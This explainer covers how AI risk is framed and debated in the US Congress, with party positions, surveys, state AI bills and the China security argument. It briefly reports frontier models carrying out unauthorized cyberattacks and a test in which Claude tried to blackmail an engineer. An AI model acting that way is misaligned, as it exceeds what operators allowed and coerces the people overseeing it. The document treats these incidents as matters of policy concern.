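# Bipartisan arguments about AI risk in US politics: national security, loss of control, economic concentration and human dignity

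## What framing means, and how AI risk reached Congress

Since 2023 the United States Congress has debated whether federal law should govern frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at any given time. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several American companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have said publicly that the result could be disastrous. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. By early December 2026 Congress had passed a few narrow laws on AI but no general law on the safety of frontier models. Advocates of such a law need votes from both parties, and they make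 four main arguments: that superintelligence endangers national security, that people could lose control of it, that it would concentrate wealth and power, and that it affronts human dignity.

Speeches about AI risk often conflate two dangers that call for different laws. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network or a terrorist group using one to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A company can reduce misuse by screening its customers and blocking dangerous requests, but these steps do little about a system that acts against the company's own wishes. Some events have features of both dangers. AP reported that frontier models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in 2026. Cyberattacks are a standard example of misuse, but the operators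 had not ordered these. The attacks are therefore evidence about control, although they don't show that people could no longer shut the systems down.

### What a frame can change

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy, although a given speech may do only some of these. For example, American news organizations covering foreign affairs during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

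Framing can change how much attention an issue gets, what people believe about it, and which remedy they support. These effects need separate names because a campaign can achieve one without the others.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether public attention to AI influences legislators' attention to it. He collected about five million tweets about AI from the public, along with tweets from members of the two Congresses that sat from 2017 to early 2021, and sorted them by whether they treated AI as an economic, geopolitical or ethical matter. Using time-series models, he found that shifts in the public's tweets about AI in general came before shifts in the legislators'. When he looked at the frames separately, the public's influence appeared only in discussion of AI's economic side, and the public had no special role in drawing legislators'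 attention to its ethics. The data predate ChatGPT and cover tweets rather than votes, but the findings give reason to doubt that every kind of public worry about AI reaches Congress equally well.

Beliefs are what people take to be true, including who or what is to blame. A reader who absorbed the cold war frame believed that communists had caused a civil war, whatever its local origins. Similarly, a voter who hears that a chatbot harmed a child may blame the software, the company or the parents, depending on who tells the story.

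The best-known evidence that framing affects which remedy people prefer comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Given this wording, 72 percent preferred Program A. When the experimenters described the same programs by how many people would die (400 for certain, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600), the preference reversed, and only 22 percent chose the certain option.

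That hypothetical choice involved no party, opponent or prior loyalty, while a legislator deciding on a bill has all three. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on the audience, because people notice and remember what fits the ideas they already hold. He also cited other researchers' finding that a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. A poll about AI that offers only one frame can therefore find majority support for a remedy that would lose it once opponents supplied another frame.

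An advocate who says only that a few American companies are trying to build superintelligence has not identified a problem or called for any action. The advocate can go on to present it as a problem of national security, loss of control, economic concentration or human dignity.

| Frame | How the sentence ends | Request to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| National security | "... and a rival government could steal it or get there first." | Security rules for AI laboratories, limits on chip exports, government testing for dangerous capabilities |
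| Loss of control | "... and nobody knows how to be sure of shutting it down." | Tests for loss of control, a mandatory shutdown mechanism, or a ban |
| Economic concentration | "... and its owners will collect the income that workers earn today." | Taxes on the gains, public ownership of a share, more bargaining power for workers |
| Human dignity | "... and they mean it to take over work and care that belong to human beings." | Prohibitions on particular uses, with some roles and decisions reserved for people |

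Congress could grant any one of these requests without resolving the other complaints. A tax on AI profits, for example, would do nothing about a system that people cannot shut down. The same frame can also support opposing policies. Fear that China will develop advanced AI first is as good a reason to build faster as it is to guard the laboratories. House Speaker Mike Johnson used that fear to argue against restrictions in September 2026, saying that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

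What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman cited the US debate before the 1991 war with Iraq, in which leaders of both parties argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone proposed negotiation. Journalists did not treat negotiation as news, so few people took it up and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Johnson's remarks contrasted a moratorium with companies that "can self-police" and left out mandatory testing, which lies between the two. An advocate who presents a ban as the only alternative to catastrophe omits the same middle option.

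### Why one party is not enough

A bill can fail at several points on its way through Congress. Committee chairs, who come from the majority party, largely decide whether a bill gets a hearing and a markup, the session where members amend it and vote on whether to advance it. In the Senate, most bills then need 60 of 100 votes to end debate (the filibuster threshold), more than either party usually holds. The president can veto whatever passes, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a possible AI markup, and Roll Call quoted his doubt about it: "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"

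### The people and organizations

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have worked together on AI in the Senate since 2023. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sat with them on the subcommittee that held the early hearings. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has written bills with two Democrats, Ted Lieu of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who trained as a physicist, served on the task force that Obernolte and Lieu led.

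OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build frontier models, and Nvidia designs the chips that train and run them. Their executives have sometimes asked for government supervision and sometimes warned against heavy rules. President Donald Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market, according to AP, and has objected to anything that might hinder it.

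The advocacy groups agree that Congress should act but disagree about what it should do. The Center for AI Policy, which called itself nonpartisan, wanted a new federal agency for frontier AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits of every frontier developer. Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop. In early December 2026, it began a seven-figure campaign modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

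### Cooperation in 2023 and 2024

Congress began to consider AI risk in earnest on 16 May 2023, when Blumenthal chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists Hawley and Blackburn among the senators present. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, discussed an agency that would license AI programs. The law firm Pillsbury listed Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. IBM's witness disagreed and asked for "precision regulation" instead, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

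No frame yet belonged to one party, and Hawley alone used several that day. PBS quoted him on what AI would mean for elections, jobs and security, while his office's release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), quoted him on "our ethical and moral responsibility to humanity, to liberty". In July the subcommittee heard from Amodei and from two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had warned about losing control of AI. But the account from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opened with his questions about Big Tech's hold on smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs.

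By September 2023 he and Blumenthal had published a joint outline for legislation. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal told a hearing that month, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Senate leaders held closed forums with executives, researchers and civil society groups that autumn, and a bipartisan group of senators published a policy roadmap on 15 May 2024.

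The House took longer and produced more detail. In February 2024 Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and appointed twelve members each, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. The 24 members came from 20 committees and consulted more than 100 experts, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). Their report, published on 17 December 2024, contained 66 findings and 85 recommendations, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Don Beyer, a Democratic member from Virginia, later told the news outlet NOTUS that the work had been "really fun" and that all 24 members had put their names to the ideas.

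The two party leaders welcomed the task force's report in different terms. In the joint release, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, Johnson spoke of keeping America ahead in a "strategic arena". Jeffries also praised the technology's promise, but he raised the risk of misuse, saying that guardrails must stop "bad actors" from exploiting it. Neither leader mentioned loss of control, and neither did the report. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024), found the word "catastrophic" only once in the report, in a footnote, and no discussion of advanced AI agents escaping human control. It also objected that the members had implicitly assumed AI would never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states in building chemical, biological or nuclear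 weapons.

The group existed to campaign on catastrophic risk, so it had an interest in making that complaint, but the word count is easy to check. The task force's twenty-four members, drawn from both parties, agreed on standards, research, deepfakes and the government's own use of AI. They made no joint recommendation on superintelligence, and their agreement on other subjects is poor evidence that they would have agreed on that one.

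### The turn of 2025 and the warnings of 2026

The report came out while Republicans were preparing to take full control of Congress and the White House, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted. Trump took office in January 2025 and chose light regulation. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS in June 2026 that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress" and that much of the earlier cooperation had "ground to a halt". Magaziner is partisan, but Republicans interviewed by NOTUS described the same division, with Democrats wanting heavier regulation than Republicans did.

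The division had exceptions. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a plan from House Republicans to block most state AI rules for ten years. The plan was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In April 2026, sixteen months after the task force's report, Lieu and Obernolte turned many of its recommendations into a bill. Trump himself signed an order in mid-2026 that added some oversight of AI companies.

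AI systems carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, and in September the industry's own leaders issued public warnings. The reaction in Congress shows that attention to AI risk, belief in the danger and support for a particular remedy do not always go together. Roll Call reported on 15 September that legislators were quick to express concern, but several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day. Republicans also disagreed about how serious the danger was. Trump called the issue a "hoax", Johnson thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax". Tillis accepted that the danger was real but, like Johnson, wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself, with Congress perhaps writing some of its rules into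 law afterwards. Hawley wanted a statute that would put the administration's informal testing of models on a firmer footing.

On the same day, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relied mainly on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits.

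On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported the result from AP's race calls and counted seven Senate seats that had flipped from the Republicans. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* listed voters' main frustrations as high prices, the Iran war and concerns about government corruption. Neither report lists AI among the causes, so the result is weak evidence of what voters want Congress to do about it. The result will change who chairs the committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, and in an interview published the day before the election he said "I'll become Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

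A month later, legislators still had no outline of such a deal. AP found several bills and drafts in circulation, some of them bipartisan, that proposed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". Legislators had not agreed on whether a federal law should preempt state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised Democrats to look for common ground with the framework that the White House had sent to Congress in March. As AP summarized it, that framework called for laws on child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI, but not on superintelligence.

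## Where Republicans and Democrats in Congress start from

Two projects in 2026 tried to work out what members across the whole of Congress think about AI, one by hand and one with language models. The first found the parties far apart on how much the government should regulate AI. The second looked at how seriously members take the most capable systems and found that this was much less closely tied to party.

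### Sorting members by hand

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, used public statements and bills to classify members of Congress as generally positive about AI, generally critical of it, or mixed. She usually labeled members critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards, and positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. She found enough material on 256 senators and representatives, about half of Congress, and emailed every member to ask whether she had placed them correctly. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she revised her labels accordingly.

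Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and less than 15 percent were critical, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical and less than 15 percent were positive. The article's party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255 members instead of 256, but one missing member would not change the pattern.

The revisions had a larger effect. After Democratic offices objected that "critical" was too simple, Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed", which lowered the party's critical share by roughly nine percentage points. One of them was Dave Min of California, who had told a roundtable that if Congress did not prepare for AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." When Mathur wrote to him, his reply also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member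 listed as more positive. Many Democrats evidently want safeguards without a reputation for opposing the technology, so an advocate who invites them to join a campaign against AI may lose some who would vote for a safety bill.

The database contains little about superintelligence. Mathur's example of positive evidence was an article by Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, about easing permits for AI infrastructure. Her example of critical evidence was a remark about privacy by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. A senator could agree with both men and still want the government to test frontier models before release. The labels are better evidence of a general attitude to regulation, and the interviews confirm this. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better." Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that the government was failing to protect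 people from concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers and dangerous chatbots.

### Scoring statements with language models

Five months earlier, *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) had addressed the danger more directly. It appeared on 16 January on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, and its author shared that worry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, a less demanding standard than superintelligence.

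The author used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity's existence, and how far competition with China shaped their views. On the China scale, members scored 0 if they never mentioned the country, 50 if they cited it among other motives, and 100 if they cited it as their only motive. The author then plotted the scores against a standard measure of each member's ideology.

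Few members of Congress had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had came from across the ideological range. The plot of members' scores on the threat to humanity looked "mostly like noise", though most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Members of both parties often mentioned China, but the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders. It describes six of the Republicans and just one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, as concerned only or mainly with winning the race against China. So members of both parties who expect very powerful AI can still disagree about whether the country should slow down.

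The method has weaknesses. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, which could reflect indifference, caution or a failed search. The author checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Some of the 21 entries rest on thin evidence. For Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, *What Washington Says About AGI* cites a remark that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies. Many people who doubt that AGI is near would agree with that. The entry for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, cites only his 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI.

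### Statements, beliefs and votes

Both maps record what members choose to say in public. Members say different things to different audiences, as Min did, and their staff often choose the words. A reader who worked in policy commented on *What Washington Says About AGI* that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill addressing it, because every bill has some flaw to cite.

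Ted Lieu's record shows how wide the gap can be between worrying about AI and being willing to legislate. The January post lists him among the members who worry about safety and quotes him as saying that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Yet while co-chairing the House task force, he told POLITICO that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on. "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm," he said, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Lieu may well have been sincere both times. He accepted the danger in general but wanted a specific harm identified before legislating.

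### What changed after the summer of 2026

*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), published on 19 November, covers the summer's cyberattacks and the September warnings, which neither map does. It grades members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 on their statements about catastrophic risk. By Amram's count, 42 senators and 120 representatives take the risk seriously enough for an A or a B. Claude assigned the initial grades. Amram then checked nearly every senator himself but checked the House less thoroughly, so the Senate figure deserves more trust.

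The counts of 21 and 162 members can't be compared to measure how much concern grew. The January list included only members who took AGI seriously, while Amram's grades concern catastrophic risk and cover a newly elected Congress. The totals also don't show how the parties divide, but they do suggest that many senators have now said something an advocate can quote back to them.

News reports from September show alarm among Republicans who were not on the January list. Ted Cruz called the subject "scary stuff" on television, and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida proposed a special session of Congress on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Johnson opposed any emergency session. Democrats disagreed among themselves too. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* contrasted Sanders's proposed ban with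 the narrower steps other Democrats preferred, such as tougher safety reviews or mandatory reports of catastrophic risks.

The party leaders still took opposing positions. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Johnson left any slowdown to the companies, while Jeffries called for "decisive congressional action immediately". Such statements are party cues, which legislators and voters use to learn their party's side of an issue. Even so, WYSO found no consensus among Republicans and described Democrats as apparently ready to wait for the midterm elections. NOTUS's percentages therefore reflect the parties' habits on regulation reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to what a particular Republican thinks about AI risk now.

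### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

State legislatures began passing AI laws years before Congress took up frontier models, and their record helps explain why some bills split the parties and others don't. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with four cases in which a state regulated AI between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four "partisan triggers", each of which can divide the parties or keep them together: how a bill defines the problem, what policy tool it uses, which groups take part, and which existing policy area it falls into.

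| Trigger | Won support from both parties | Divided the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Software whose workings nobody outside can inspect (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance (Colorado, 2021) |
| Policy tool | Telling job applicants that AI will review their video interviews and getting their consent (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race to the state (Illinois, 2021) |
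| Groups taking part | Six academics testifying on facial recognition (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Policy area | Government use of AI in schools as well as policing (Colorado, 2022) | Regulation of private insurers (Colorado, 2021) |

Only a small group of Republicans voted against the 2021 Illinois bill. The Colorado insurance bill passed on a party-line vote, but a year later some of its opponents voted to restrict facial recognition.

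The triggers appeared together in the debate over the Idaho bill, which concerned software that estimates whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could carry racial bias, and the bill required proof that it was free of bias. Representative Hartgen, an opponent, denied that such bias existed. A defense lawyers' association also objected, saying that cash bail was the real injustice and that the bill was a "solution in search of a problem".

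The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then redefined the problem, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. People could accept this complaint without agreeing about race. After the bill only narrowly passed out of committee, legislators removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept a requirement to open its documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

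The groups involved made the bill easier for Republicans to support. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release defendants without bail, helped draft it, so Republicans could back regulation and an established industry at once. The American Civil Liberties Union testified about a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used for Medicaid decisions. Its testimony moved the debate from criminal justice, where the parties had long disagreed, to the government's use of AI in general. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

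Jacobson and colleagues call this last move "subsystem shopping", in which advocates look for the policy area where their proposal will meet the least partisan resistance. Areas with strong issue ownership, where the public habitually trusts one party more than the other, are often the ones to avoid. The Idaho advocates won by giving up part of what they had asked for, since a public document can reveal a biased system but does not forbid it. The researchers warn that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", where Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to head off a stronger one.

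The survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, suggests the same. The researchers wrote to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the respondents, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

Most respondents in both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Of all respondents, 65 percent wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference by party. But while 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, only 38 percent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred oversight without formal rules. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.

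The gap between the parties also depended on how AI was used. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. The parties were almost level on self-driving cars. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so small differences mean little, but gaps of more than 30 points are harder to dismiss.

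All four cases are bills that passed, so they cannot show how often a trigger stops a bill from passing. They also predate ChatGPT. They may still apply to Congress, where they suggest that a testing requirement will divide the parties less than a new regulatory agency would, even when both address the same fear. Individual Republicans can depart from this pattern, as Lindsey Graham did when he supported an AI agency in 2023.

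### Local officials and state votes

Two older studies have conflicting findings on whether the parties were moving together or apart. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials in counties, cities and townships before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 percent of 524 officials in 2022 to 74 percent of 504 in 2023. It rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

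As in the survey of state legislators, the parties held similar views on most of AI's likely effects and differed more over policy. Some remedies had little support. Only 24 percent of the officials favored a universal basic income, and 58 percent rejected it. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Votes in state legislatures moved the other way. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. AI bills divided the parties less than the average bill at first, but more by 2022. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protected consumers, while bills to promote economic development showed no clear party pattern. The researchers did not claim to know what caused the rise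 in party voting, and with only 32 roll calls over four years, one or two contentious bills could have affected the trend.

The studies cover different officials and overlap only in 2022, so they could both be right. They also measured different things. An official can tell a survey that the government should regulate AI without having to choose a specific rule, decide who enforces it or upset a local employer, as a legislator voting on a bill must. Support for "regulation" in general, whether from officials or in polls of the public, therefore overstates how many votes any particular law would get.

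### Reading one legislator's position

An advocate can learn more about an individual member from the member's committees, past bills, district, party cues and stated concerns than from either map. Cruz is a useful example because the September reports quoted him sounding alarmed.

What members of Congress can do depends on their committee seats. As a committee chair in 2026, Cruz could schedule a markup, which most senators alarmed about AI could not. He will lose that power when the new Congress meets, and advocates will need to revise their lists of important members. The House may also change, because Democrats there were considering a select committee on AI before the election.

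Past bills show which policy tools a member has accepted. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the sponsor, cosponsors, committee and enforcement method of federal AI bills, and Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups active bills by subject. It matters whether a member has backed reports, tests, licenses or bans, since support for one does not imply support for the next. Recorded votes would be stronger evidence than sponsorship, but the best-known ones are too lopsided to distinguish members' positions. For example, Cruz and Sanders voted the same way in the 99–1 vote on state AI rules.

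Members of Congress face pressures from their districts and states that have little to do with superintelligence. NOTUS noted that voters in both parties mostly oppose AI data centers near their homes. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, expected constituents who lost their jobs to demand an answer from her. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that promotes marriage and family life, named Texas among the Republican states that had led in holding technology companies accountable, according to WYSO. A senator from Texas who votes to override state AI laws may therefore have to explain that vote to Republicans at home.

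Party cues indicate the political consequences of a vote. Republicans take their main cue from Trump, who has attacked regulation but had earlier said that he favored kill switches, according to Hindustan Times. Members can cite the parts of a leader's record that support their position to protect themselves from criticism. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, for example, called for investment in ways to understand and control AI systems and pointed out that Trump's AI action plan had identified the same areas.

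Named concerns come last because they are the easiest to misread. "Scary stuff" could refer to almost anything, so an advocate should look for the specific harm a member describes. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has warned about misuse, saying that "bad guys can use artificial intelligence to create new pandemics". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, has asked whether a country could lose control of an AI that then acts independently. Cruz said he hoped to make progress on a bill Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was preparing on AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats. The bill would require developers to test their models with government experts.

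The evidence suggests that Cruz might support testing for weapons risks if the bill had sponsors in both parties. It gives no sign that he would support a ban on superintelligence, though someone who heard only the television interview could easily have assumed he would. Each entry in such a profile needs a date, because what many members were willing to say changed in September. The advocate can then ask the member's office to confirm the profile, as Mathur did, though the reply may be milder than the record.

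## The national security argument

Legislators in both parties bring up China when they talk about AI, but people who call AI a national security issue may want any of four things from Congress.

| Aim | Danger | Request to Congress | Effect on American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat China | China builds the most capable AI first, or the rest of the world adopts Chinese systems | Fewer rules, faster construction of data centers, more military use of AI | Fewer restrictions |
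| Deny China | China buys or smuggles American chips, or steals American models | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better security at AI laboratories | Lost sales for chipmakers, higher security costs for laboratories |
| Stop misuse | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Government tests of what models can do | A model that fails a test may come out late or not at all |
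| Restrain superintelligence | Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe whichever country builds it | A treaty with China and a way to verify it | Limits on their most ambitious work |

Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers set during training. A thief can then run the model without paying to train it.

Export controls and laboratory security don't stop American companies from building more capable systems. An advocate can therefore convince a senator that China is dangerous and win a vote on chip export controls without getting any closer to a law on superintelligence.

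### Why rivalry with China leads to opposite policies

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes two administrations that wanted to stay ahead of China but took opposite approaches to chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Some of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, so on this view every advanced chip sold to China narrows the American lead.

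Several of Trump's officials and advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to develop its own. Nvidia has made a similar case against export controls.

The two sides disagree about what the United States and China are racing for. Selling chips to a rival is reckless if the race ends when somebody builds AGI, but if it is a continuing contest for customers, refusing to sell gives them up. Telling a legislator that China is a rival does not settle the dispute, because Sacks and the Biden officials already agreed on that.

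Safety rules divide people in a similar way, because they can slow American companies but also make it harder for China to steal a dangerous model.

### Mark Beall's two races

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Mark Beall, one of three witnesses, used the committee's concern about China to introduce a concern about superintelligence. "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two," he wrote in testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives.

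The first race Beall described is for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. Great powers have competed for such advantages before, and he thought the United States could win. He called the second race, to build superintelligence, "humanity against time and our own creation". He warned of an existential crisis if any nation built superintelligence under present conditions, though he considered a hostile nation especially dangerous. Some lawmakers in the United Kingdom also call superintelligence a security threat.

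Beall recommended that the United States "protect, promote, and prepare". To protect its technology, he said, it should stop Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing and downloading American work. To promote it, the government should remove regulations, get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers in days instead of months or years, and supply allies before they turn to China. To prepare, the government should be open to a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence. Beall compared the superintelligence race to the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers stepped back from nuclear war, and said the race "cannot be won – only survived". He said "maybe there could be a deal" if the two countries could verify each other's compliance.

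Beall offered members who were worried about China nearly everything they already wanted before asking them to consider something new. They could fear superintelligence and still support competing with China. They could also accept his first two recommendations and ignore the third, the only one that might restrain American developers.

Beall's combination of "deregulation and acceleration" with a possible treaty works only if a law can separate ordinary AI from superintelligence. Companies use many of the same chips, researchers and methods for both, and his written testimony gave no test for telling them apart. He came closer to one when Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican, asked what line China must not cross. Beall named automated research and development, in which AI systems improve AI, but did not explain how inspectors would detect it.

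Beall also mixed misuse with loss of control. He said that superintelligent systems could destroy electrical grids, create incurable viruses and empty bank accounts if they were "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". A legislator worried mainly about misuse could reasonably respond with tighter export controls instead of a treaty.

### How members responded

Members of both parties took the danger seriously. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked another witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, about a test in which the company's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark tried to reassure him by pointing to safety testing. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer."

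Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". He was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require that AGI follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, the Hawaii Democrat, raised loss of control at the end of her speaking time, so the witnesses had no chance to answer.

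The idea of winning the race to superintelligence also remained popular in both parties. Beall had just told the committee that nobody could win it when Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. When Moran asked about a red line, he meant one for China, although Beall's warning had covered every country.

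Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to taking up the idea of a treaty when he suggested an international framework like the Geneva Conventions and asked Beall what it should contain. Beall began with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and time ran out soon after he got to superintelligence. Advocates who have five minutes with a member would do better to start with their most important request.

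Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety work to airbags and seat belts, which had made people more willing to buy cars. The third witness, defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, thought too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down. When another member asked whether independent checks on AI models should be required, Clark said it was too early to decide. He wanted the government and industry to agree on tests first, ideally within a year.

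Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about Anthropic staff who had worked in the Biden administration or at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on catastrophic risks. Her question shows how an argument about China can become partisan because of who makes it.

### What voters choose when the lead has a price

Opponents of AI rules, including Trump and Ted Cruz, say that the United States could lose its lead over China if it regulates AI. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and most preferred stricter rules even if these meant "potentially ceding" the lead to China, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

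Change Research asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, and a majority in each party preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive globally. Republican support appears weaker in the 2026 survey, but the downside described in the question had changed from lower competitiveness to losing the lead to China, so the two surveys can't show that Republican opinion changed.

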